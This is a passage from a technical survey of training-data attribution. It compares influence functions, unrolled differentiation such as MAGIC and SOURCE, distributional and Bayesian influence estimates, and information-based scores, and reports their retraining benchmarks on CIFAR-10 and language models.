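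The derivative of a training run can also fail to predict the effect of removing an example, even when its final value looks normal. In the earlier loss with two wells, one run starts at −0.05 and moves by small steps to −1. The unrolled response rises to about 7.6 as the weight leaves the hump, then falls back to ½ in the well. Unrolling therefore gives the same final prediction as the influence function, and both miss that the run ends in the other well when the example is removed.

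Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge influence methods by retraining from scratch. They recommend predicting over only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, reporting accuracy as a function of the step, and using the same batches in both runs. Within these limits, they suggest correcting a wrong prediction by finding the 50 training examples that most supported it, changing their labels to the right answer, and fine-tuning on them for at most 50 steps.

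On the sentiment task, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples with the same label. On CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. Another version, which gave extra weight to the examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, worked for sentiment but not for CIFAR-10, where only 54% of those examples had the desired label.

### From one step to a whole run

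Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced unrolled influence in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). They asked what would happen if a single step left out one example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the resulting formula. Apart from a division by the batch size, leaving the example out of step s changes the final measurement by about

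η ∇mᵀ(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{s+1})∇ℓ(θₛ).

Each factor in brackets represents the effect of one later step on the change. With curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, an initial change of 0.1 shrinks to 0.035 after ten steps, whereas in a flat direction it stays at 0.1. If training passes over the data several times, removing an example from one step is a smaller intervention than removing it from the dataset.

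The formula requires curvature information from every step after s. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse published in 2024, reduces the work by dividing training into a few segments and treating the Hessian and gradients as constant within each. The recursion then has a closed form. For example, in a direction with curvature 1 and gradient 1, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 turn a response r into 0.35r + 0.65. The method requires only a few checkpoints per segment, and the model need not have converged. However, averaging over a segment discards how the Hessian and gradients changed within it.

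*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops this approximation and computes the exact derivative of the run. The recursion for r runs forward and gives one example's effect on every measurement. A backward calculation is more useful for attribution because it gives the effects of all the examples on a single measurement.

The backward pass starts with ∇m at the final weights. At each step, from last to first, it takes the dot product of the current vector with η∇ℓ for each example in that step's batch, then multiplies the vector by I − ηH and moves to the step before. Adding up an example's dot products gives its influence. (For optimisers with memory, such as Adam, the same procedure covers the running averages as well as the weights.)

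This calculation needs the weights in reverse order, but saving every intermediate state would take too much storage. For a run of T steps, the REPLAY algorithm keeps about log T states at a time and recomputes the rest, for a total of T + T log T training steps. In practice, one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1% of the training data, retraining with everything else unchanged, and comparing predicted and actual losses by LDS. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, unlike those of the baselines. Accuracy fell as the share of removed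 data rose towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

These scores are evidence against reading Schioppa and colleagues' Theorem 3 as a general prohibition on first-order prediction. A first-order prediction ranked the outcomes almost perfectly, even though the runs started from the original initial weights, or from the pretrained ones for fine-tuning, and continued to the end. But the baselines were at some disadvantage, because they approximate the average effect over many runs and the test used one particular run.

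### Attributing many predictions at once

MAGIC needs three to five times the computation of a training run for each test example, so a study of 500 predictions would need the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this by using the linearity of differentiation. If the backward pass starts with a weighted sum of several measurements' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. A limited number of these passes can therefore capture much of what the predictions have in common.

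They propose two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimise the squared error in reconstructing the whole table of influence scores, so it favours predictions with large scores. SPELL gives every prediction equal importance, which suits the LDS better.

| LDS on 500 predictions, 1% of data removed | 50 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays (full MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, SPELL | 0.335 | 0.454 | 0.909 |
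| CIFAR-10 network, MAGE | 0.236 | 0.343 | 0.909 |
| Small language model, SPELL | 0.393 | 0.545 | 0.995 |
| Small language model, MAGE | 0.298 | 0.434 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth as many replays roughly halves the score, even with the better method, and each replay also needs an extra forward pass. On CIFAR-10, MAGE with 100 replays reconstructed the table with a relative error of only 0.16 but still had the lower LDS. A table can have a low overall error and be inaccurate for the many predictions whose scores are small.

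### Training recipes smooth enough to differentiate

The exact derivative is useful only if the final model changes smoothly with the example weights. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures do not meet this condition, and that finding a smoother version can take work. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initial weights, but the attribution then leaves out whatever the model learned in those steps.

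Adam is one source of trouble because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average v of squared gradients, and the slope of √v is infinite at v = 0. Adding a small constant inside the root, called root-epsilon, keeps the slope finite. A constant of 10⁻⁶ gives a slope of 500 at v = 0. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library for data attribution, describes this setting as sensitive and uses 10⁻⁶ to fine-tune GPT-2. In a test against 400 retrained models, it obtained scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC comparable to those their developers had published.

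Pretraining is much harder to differentiate through than fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used the same library on models that learned arithmetic from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. The smaller model had 86 million weights and trained for 30,518 steps. In the backward pass through the full run, the vector grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite.

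Capping the length of the vector during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but not accurate. The LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 retrained models each. Raising root-epsilon to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² prevented the model from learning arithmetic at all. No tested setting gave both a capable model and stable scores for the full run.

Attribution was much more accurate over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues restarted from a checkpoint, trained for a limited number of steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. In one window of the 86-million-weight model, the LDS was 0.96 with a root-epsilon of 10⁻⁶, while a root-epsilon of zero gave non-finite scores. For a model with 152 million weights, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step windows and about 0.99 in three of them. A plain dot product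 of gradients at the starting checkpoint, which ignores the steps that follow, scored close to zero on the windows where they tried it.

With the smaller model and 256 sequences per batch, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 for a 100-step window to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. The scores were exact derivatives rather than stale estimates from one checkpoint, so this result supports Schioppa and colleagues' advice more directly than their second experiment did. Scores for a window also don't measure the influence of documents the model read before the window began.

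Deng and colleagues separated the sources of error in more detail, using Hara and colleagues' single-step removals as the target. The largest avoidable error came from applying the recursion for SGD to models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay. They derived a recursion for AdamW and measured the Spearman correlation between each recursion's estimates and the results of retraining.

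| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD recursion | AdamW recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

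Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but lowering the learning rate often helped as much or more. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of the change in the weights. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal, the two quantities that make up S in Theorem 3. Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of this error that needs no retraining and correlated with the true error at between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

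### One run, one seed

Fixing the initial weights and batch order makes the derivative well defined, but the derivative then applies only to training runs that use those choices. Ilyas and Engstrom call this task single-model attribution. They split the error of any prediction into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from randomness in training. The retraining used to score the predictions keeps the same initial weights and batch order, so the second part is zero and a near-perfect score is possible.

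They argue that people often want to know about a specific model, such as one already in use. Unrolling can tell them about that model only if the developer kept enough records to replay the training run. The result also describes a single hypothetical run, in which the example had less weight and all the random choices were the same.

The results depend heavily on those choices. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of training text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers, and the rank correlations never exceeded 0.09. The top 5% of two rankings overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A block that ranks highly may well have mattered in that run, but its rank is not a stable property of the text.

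Broader patterns were more stable across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and isolated arithmetic facts were more than twice as common in the most helpful 5% of blocks as in all blocks. They were about as over-represented in the most harmful 5%, so the pattern reflects how strongly such text affects the model, whether it helps or harms. To find the net effect, Lee and colleagues deleted each kind of text and retrained the model. It solved none of 200 test problems without worked examples, compared with an average of 148 after they deleted the same amount of text at random.

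*Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects language models' values, encountered the same dependence on document order. Pilot work for a separate experiment had suggested that single-seed scores can contain noise that the usual validation doesn't detect, so the researchers ran MAGIC with five seeds for each set of test questions. Averaging over seeds gives an estimate for the training procedure instead of one run, but each seed needs its own training run and backward pass.

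## Influence on a distribution of trained models

Training the same network on the same data with a different seed gives different weights. A training procedure therefore determines a probability distribution over trained models, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask how removing an example shifts this distribution. The shift is well defined however many minimisers the loss has, because the random choice of initial weights and batches produces a distribution of final weights for any dataset.

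In the earlier example with two wells, J(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 and ℓ(θ) = θ, the global minimiser jumps at ε = 0, but the mean final weight over training runs changes smoothly there. Suppose each run starts at a point drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and follows gradient descent with small steps. Half the runs end at −1 and half at +1, so the mean final weight is 0. Downweighting the example by ε = 0.1 moves the peak between the wells from 0 to about −0.101, so about 45% of runs now end at −0.946 and 55% at 1.047. The mean rises to 0.151, and its slope at ε = 0 is 1.5.

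The influence function gives only a third of that slope. It moves every final weight by ε/2 within its own well, so it predicts a mean of 0.05. The rest of the change comes from the 5% of runs that end in a different well, each of which moves by about 2. (Averaging the unrolled response over a practical number of runs would usually miss this part too.)

### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

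Let X be the measurement on a model trained with all the data, and Y the measurement on a model trained without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence as any chosen measure of how the distributions of X and Y differ. Mean influence is the difference between the two means, and variance influence is the increase in variance from removing the example. Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance the values of X must move to match the distribution of Y.

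An example can have zero mean influence and still change the distribution of a measurement across trained models. Suppose half the models trained on all the data give a measurement of 0.9 and half give 1.1, while without the example half give 0 and half give 2. The mean is 1 in both cases, so the mean influence is zero. But removing the example raises the variance from 0.01 to 1, and the Wasserstein influence is 0.9.

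To estimate these quantities without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train many models on the full dataset and compute each model's unrolled response. Shifting a model's weights by 1/N times its response gives an approximate sample from the distribution of models trained without the example. They also use influence functions in place of the unrolled response, because their Theorem 2 relates the two late in training and influence functions take less computation.

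In a one-dimensional regression task, the training point with the largest mean influence was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the mean prediction only modestly, but it made the predictions of different runs spread out much more. On MNIST, influence functions predicted that removing certain images would change the variance of a measurement a lot and its mean only a little. Retraining without those images produced the predicted changes.

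In a larger comparison, networks were trained on 20 random subsets of the data, each missing 10% of the examples, with 50 seeds per subset. The subsets were then ranked by mean, variance and Wasserstein influence. The top tenths of the mean and Wasserstein rankings overlapped by 47% on UCI Concrete and 54% on MNIST. For the mean and variance rankings, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, about the same as for two random rankings. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%.

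Only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance in this comparison. The MNIST demonstration shows that influence functions can find some images that affect the variance, but is weak evidence that they rank variance effects well in general. Errors of scale are part of the difficulty, because doubling every predicted shift can change a ranking by variance or Wasserstein influence, though it leaves a ranking by mean influence unchanged. EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation to the curvature, often gets the scale wrong by a large factor. To correct this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues rescaled the approximate inverse so that it came as close as possible to undoing the true Hessian on the training gradients, which improved the scores slightly.

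### Why leave-one-out tests look so bad

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use the distributional view to reinterpret the poor leave-one-out results that Basu and colleagues reported. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, while two training runs on the same data can differ a lot. A low correlation between influence predictions and single retraining runs may therefore come from retraining noise, even if the predictions are good.

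For example, suppose the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 1, and the result of retraining has a standard deviation of 20 between seeds. Perfect predictions of these effects would then have a correlation of only 0.05 with the results of single runs. Averaging the results over 100 seeds per example would raise the correlation to 0.45, and averaging over 1,600 seeds would raise it to 0.89.

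In their experiment on UCI Concrete, they removed single examples, retrained a small network with many seeds, and compared its output on one test input with the output predicted by unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds, even though the full and retrained models used independent seeds.

This is good evidence that a leave-one-out effect can exist and be predictable even when one cannot detect it from a single run. It is less clear that noise explains the earlier failures of influence functions. The experiment tested unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run, on one small network. Basu and colleagues mostly retrained from the same trained weights, which removes one of the main sources of randomness between runs.

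Attribution scores can also vary between runs. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) treated the scores as random variables instead of fixed estimates, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026).

### The low-temperature limit

The distribution that training produces is hard to analyse, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues' Theorem 3 replaces it with a Boltzmann distribution. Its density at weights θ is proportional to

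exp(−β[J(θ) − εℓ(θ)]),

where β is the inverse temperature. At low temperature, when β is large, nearly all the probability lies where the perturbed loss is lowest. They chose this distribution because of its link to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that resembles SGD with Gaussian noise added to each step. The Boltzmann distribution is the limiting distribution of SGLD.

The theorem concerns smooth rules that move each set of weights θ to θ + εr(θ) to bring the distribution at ε = 0 close to the one at ε. The remaining mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by β, in the limit as β goes to infinity. According to the theorem, for small enough ε, the best r equals the pseudo-inverse response H⁺∇ℓ at every global minimiser. Samples from the original distribution, shifted by their influence functions, would then be the best available approximation to samples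 from the new one.

In the proof, the low-temperature mismatch reduces to the amount by which the average perturbed loss of the shifted weights exceeds its minimum. To second order in ε, the part that depends on r is

ε²(½rᵀHr − ∇ℓ·r),

averaged over the minimisers. This is lowest when Hr = ∇ℓ, and H⁺∇ℓ is one solution. If the minimisers form a continuum, adding a displacement along it gives another solution with the same second-order value. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the divergence does not depend on the coordinates used for the weights. The pseudo-inverse does depend on them, so this criterion cannot single it out from the other solutions.

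Dividing by β also removes any mismatch that stays finite as the temperature falls, such as a change in how probability is spread along a continuum of minimisers. The theorem therefore supports the predicted movement away from the old set of minimisers, but not predictions about which of the new minimisers become more likely.

The strongest assumption is that the example's loss is the same at every global minimiser. The two-well loss violates it, because ℓ is −1 in one well and +1 in the other. At ε = 0.1, the right-hand well is deeper by about 0.2, which makes it several times as probable as the left-hand well at β = 10 and hundreds of millions of times as probable at β = 100. A small change to an even split between the wells cannot reproduce these ratios.

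The condition holds when the minimisers differ only by symmetries of the network. It also holds under squared error if every global minimiser fits all the data exactly, but then every gradient is zero, so the predicted shift is also zero. Real training runs usually end at weights that are not exact global minimisers, and two networks with equally low training loss can perform differently on the same example.

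### Influence as a covariance

The jump between wells becomes a gradual change if β stays fixed. Suppose β = N and there is no regularisation, so exp(−βJ) = exp(−Σℓᵢ), with the sum over the training examples. If each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example, this is the Bayesian posterior over the weights with a flat prior. Removing an example with loss ℓ multiplies the density at θ by exp(ℓ(θ)). In the two-well model, this raises the density at +1 relative to the density at −1 by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

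The Bayesian influence function is the rate at which the posterior mean of a measurement changes as an example loses weight. Let p(θ) be the posterior density, including any prior, and multiply it by exp(δℓ(θ)), where δ = Nε runs from 0 (full weight) to 1 (removed). The mean of the measurement is then

∫ m(θ) exp(δℓ(θ)) p(θ) dθ / ∫ exp(δℓ(θ)) p(θ) dθ.

Differentiating either integral with respect to δ multiplies its integrand by ℓ(θ). At δ = 0, the quotient rule gives

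E[mℓ] − E[m]E[ℓ] = Cov(m, ℓ).

The estimated effect of removing an example is therefore the covariance between the measurement and the example's loss. This covariance is positive if models that do badly on the training example also tend to do badly on the test example, in which case removing the training example raises the expected test loss.

The derivation contains no minimiser and no derivative with respect to the weights, so it needs no Hessian. It requires only that the integrals be finite and allow differentiation. It works even for a distribution over two unrelated models. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on the training example and 0.2 on the test example, model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.6, and each has probability ½. The covariance is 0.02, so the formula predicts that the expected test loss rises from 0.4 to 0.42 when the example is removed. The exact value, found by reweighting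 the two models, is 0.4199.

Statisticians had used this covariance formula before. Kreer and colleagues adapted it to a single trained network. For a large network, it is impractical to sample from the whole posterior, and the posterior may not even exist. In the two-weight model f = uv with a flat prior, the curve of minimisers is infinitely long and the integral of the density diverges. Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ*, which gives a density proportional to

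exp(−Σℓᵢ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

The localisation strength γ controls how far the distribution spreads around θ*. The influence estimate is still Cov(m, ℓ), now taken over this local distribution.

### Agreement with damping, and where it ends

The added term is the same penalty on distance that damping introduces. If θ* is a minimiser with an invertible Hessian and there is a lot of data, the local distribution is close to a Gaussian centred on θ*, with covariance (NH + γI)⁻¹. Treating m and ℓ as linear near θ* then gives

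Cov(m, ℓ) ≈ (1/N) ∇mᵀ(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹∇ℓ.

This is the damped influence estimate with λ = γ/N. Kreer and colleagues also derive the next term, which involves the curvatures of m and ℓ. They note that the Gaussian approximation fails for deep networks, so they sample from the distribution instead of using this formula.

A Gaussian example shows how much the covariance can depend on γ. Suppose the summed loss has Hessian diag(10, 0), so it is curved in the first direction and flat in the second, and let γ = 0.1. The variances of the local distribution are then 1/10.1 ≈ 0.099 and 1/0.1 = 10. If ∇m and ∇ℓ are both (1, 1), the covariance is 0.099 + 10 = 10.099, and 99% of it comes from the flat direction. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises the flat direction's contribution to 100 but hardly changes the curved direction's.

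The flat direction affects the influence estimate only if both gradients have a component along it. If both gradients are (1, 0.01), the flat direction contributes 0.001 to the estimate at γ = 0.1, about 1% of the total. At γ = 0.001 it contributes 0.1, which is half. An example's gradient can have a component along a flat direction of the summed loss if another example's gradient cancels it. For instance, the losses 2.5θ₁² + θ₂ and 2.5θ₁² − θ₂ add up to 5θ₁², whose Hessian is diag(10, 0). Each loss has a nonzero slope along θ₂, so the estimated influence of either example on θ₂ is proportional to 1/γ.

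When the loss is exactly quadratic and m and ℓ are linear, the Bayesian version gives the same answer as damping and depends on the same arbitrary constant. The two answers differ when the flat direction curves. In the circular trough, with ℓ = θ₁ and training ending at (0, 1), the damped estimate again grows without limit, but sampled weights can only spread around the circle. The table gives both estimates of how much removing the example changes m = θ₁, assuming enough data to keep the weights very close to the circle.

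| Localisation strength γ | Damped estimate | Covariance over the local distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.446 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.499 |

With a strong penalty, the distribution covers a short, nearly straight arc, so the estimates agree. With a weak penalty, the covariance levels off at ½ and is close to the true value for this distribution. With no penalty, removing the example moves the mean of θ₁ from 0 to 0.446, compared with a predicted 0.5. The case with no penalty is the best one for the Bayesian influence function, because the classical formula has no solution there.

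### Sampling around a trained network

Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance with SGLD. The sampler starts at θ* and repeats the step

θ ← θ − (η/2)[βg + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise,

where g is the average gradient on a random batch and η is the step size. The noise is Gaussian with variance η in each direction. The βg term pulls the weights towards low training loss, the γ term pulls them back towards θ*, and the noise keeps them moving.

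At each step, the procedure records the loss on every training example under study and every test example. Kreer and colleagues usually run several independent chains. They calculate the sample covariance between the losses of each training example and each test example. In practice they prefer a variant that rescales the steps for each weight, as the RMSprop optimiser does. For language models they can record the loss on each token separately, which gives the influence of every token on every other token with little extra computation. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, the most strongly linked pairs included "She" and the French "elle", and "3" and "three".

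### Retraining results

The main test used a residual network with about 2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Kreer and colleagues retrained it on 100 random subsets of the data and calculated the LDS for several methods, repeating the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian estimates matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better with fewer training images to attribute and slightly worse with more. Both methods beat plain gradient dot products and TRAK, which linearises the network and compares randomly projected gradients.

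The scores varied widely between seeds, but EK-FAC and the Bayesian method rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples. The design may also have contributed, because the network that supplied the scores trained for eight passes over the data and the retrained networks for only one. The formula they give for the LDS correlates predictions across test images within each retrained model, rather than across retrained models, so their values may not be comparable with the LDS values in earlier sections.

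The Bayesian estimates did worse on language models. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-weight model on random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages. The best score the Bayesian estimates reached in a wide search over the sampler's settings was 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient dot products, which ignore curvature. All three scores varied a lot. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poor sampling and expect better samplers to close it, but they have not yet shown this.

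Which method is more efficient depends on the size of the model and the number of predictions to explain. EK-FAC must first fit and store its approximation, and the time this takes grows with the cube of each layer's width. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, the stored results took up 41 GiB, but an investigator can reuse them for any number of predictions. The Bayesian method has no fitting stage, but every draw requires a forward pass over all the training and test examples under study.

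On the small image network, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method. On the largest language models, with 400 training sequences, 18 test prompts and 2,000 draws, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain any models at this scale, so they did not establish which method is more accurate there. The small number of sequences also matters, because scoring every document in a pretraining dataset with 2,000 draws would take 2,000 forward passes over the whole dataset.

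### Which distribution?

The covariance is well defined once a distribution is chosen, but that choice includes γ and β. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, γ was 10,000 and β was 200, whereas sampling from the posterior would require β to equal the number of training images, 47,500. If the local distribution is roughly Gaussian, these settings correspond to damping the average loss with λ = γ/β = 50. The data would then constrain a direction more than the penalty does only if the curvature in that direction were above 50. EK-FAC used a damping of 10⁻⁸ in the same experiment and scored about the same. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous account of how to choose these settings.

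The sampler may not reach the chosen distribution. The usual guarantees for SGLD may not hold near the degenerate minimisers of neural networks, and short chains that start at θ* may explore only part of the region around it. Kreer and colleagues think better samplers could solve this problem, whereas the error from EK-FAC's assumed matrix structure remains however much data is used in the fit. On CIFAR-10, the scores were stable across a wide range of settings as long as the chains converged, but on the language model they were sensitive to the settings.

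Even perfect samples from the Boltzmann distribution may not match the distribution of models that training produces. The two-well loss has wells of equal depth and width, so its Boltzmann distribution gives each well probability ½. If training runs start at random points between −1 and 3, a quarter end in the left-hand well and three quarters in the right. Kreer and colleagues expect their estimates to predict retraining to the extent that stochastic gradient methods approximate Bayesian inference, but it is only a hypothesis that these methods do so for networks in general.

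Like other methods that start from the finished weights, the local version can miss the effect of an example that the model fits exactly. In the earlier linear model with three weights, the second example's loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², which is symmetric about the trained weights. The covariance between this loss and the test output θ₂ is therefore zero, although retraining from a cold start without the example changes that output.

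### Influence during training

The local covariance does not require a minimiser, so researchers can compute it at any checkpoint. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used it to follow how the influence of training examples changes as a network learns.

If the distribution of trained models is split between two kinds of solution, with probability π on the first and 1 − π on the second, the covariance between two losses is the average covariance within each kind, plus π(1 − π) times the product of the differences in mean loss between the two kinds. In the earlier example with models A and B, the covariance consists only of this second term, ¼ × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.02. The second term is largest when π = ½, so influence may peak while a network is moving from one kind of solution to another. The term can also change sign if one transition lowers the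 loss on both examples and a later one lowers it on the first but raises it on the second.

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and at that stage the "dog" example helped it learn "sparrow". Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made "sparrow" harder to learn. Leave-one-out retraining and damped influence functions gave similar patterns over time, so the sign changes are not an artefact of the Bayesian method. Leaving an example out for a short period had the greatest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

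In language models, Lee and colleagues looked at tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The influence of such tokens on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked at about 30,000, in line with earlier findings on when these models learn to copy patterns. In a small model trained from scratch, giving these patterns extra weight just as the ability began to form sped up learning more than adding the weight earlier did. This intervention is stronger evidence than the influence curves because it changed the training. The theory's connection to real training is still incomplete, and Lee and colleagues name the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD as their main theoretical problem.

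### Attribution by lost information

Tailor and colleagues use a distribution over models to ask a different question: how much more uncertain would a prediction be without certain training examples? They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a Gaussian prediction, the information lost by removing a set of examples is

½ log(variance without them / variance with them).

The distribution of trained models comes from linearising the network at its trained weights and treating the linear model as a Bayesian regression. If any noise is assumed in the targets, this distribution is unique, even when the training loss has a continuum of minimisers.

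This score can detect an example that the model fits exactly, because it depends on the gradients of the model's outputs rather than of its losses. If each weight in the three-weight model has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, the variance of the prediction θ₂ is about 0.02 with both examples and 1 without the second. Removing the second example therefore loses about 2 nats (the unit of information with natural logarithms). However, the score is never negative and does not depend on the training targets, so it cannot show whether removing an example would raise or lower the prediction.

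Tailor and colleagues tested whether the score could find training examples known to matter. They stamped a small pattern onto 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using a different pattern for each class, and changed those images' labels. The network learned to misclassify any image with one of these patterns. Each test image with a pattern had 50 relevant training images. The information score placed all 50 in its top 50, while influence functions with EK-FAC placed 5.8% of them there on average. A simple similarity measure, which compares the network's internal representations of the images, did nearly as well as the information score on this task, placing 98.5% there.

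They also removed the highest-ranked training images of the same class as a correctly classified test image, retrained the network, and checked whether it now misclassified that image. The information scores did best on a set of clothing images and were close to TRAK on CIFAR-10. On a language task, influence functions with EK-FAC were strongest when only a few examples were removed. A prediction therefore often depends on the examples that reduce uncertainty about it, but the two rankings can differ.
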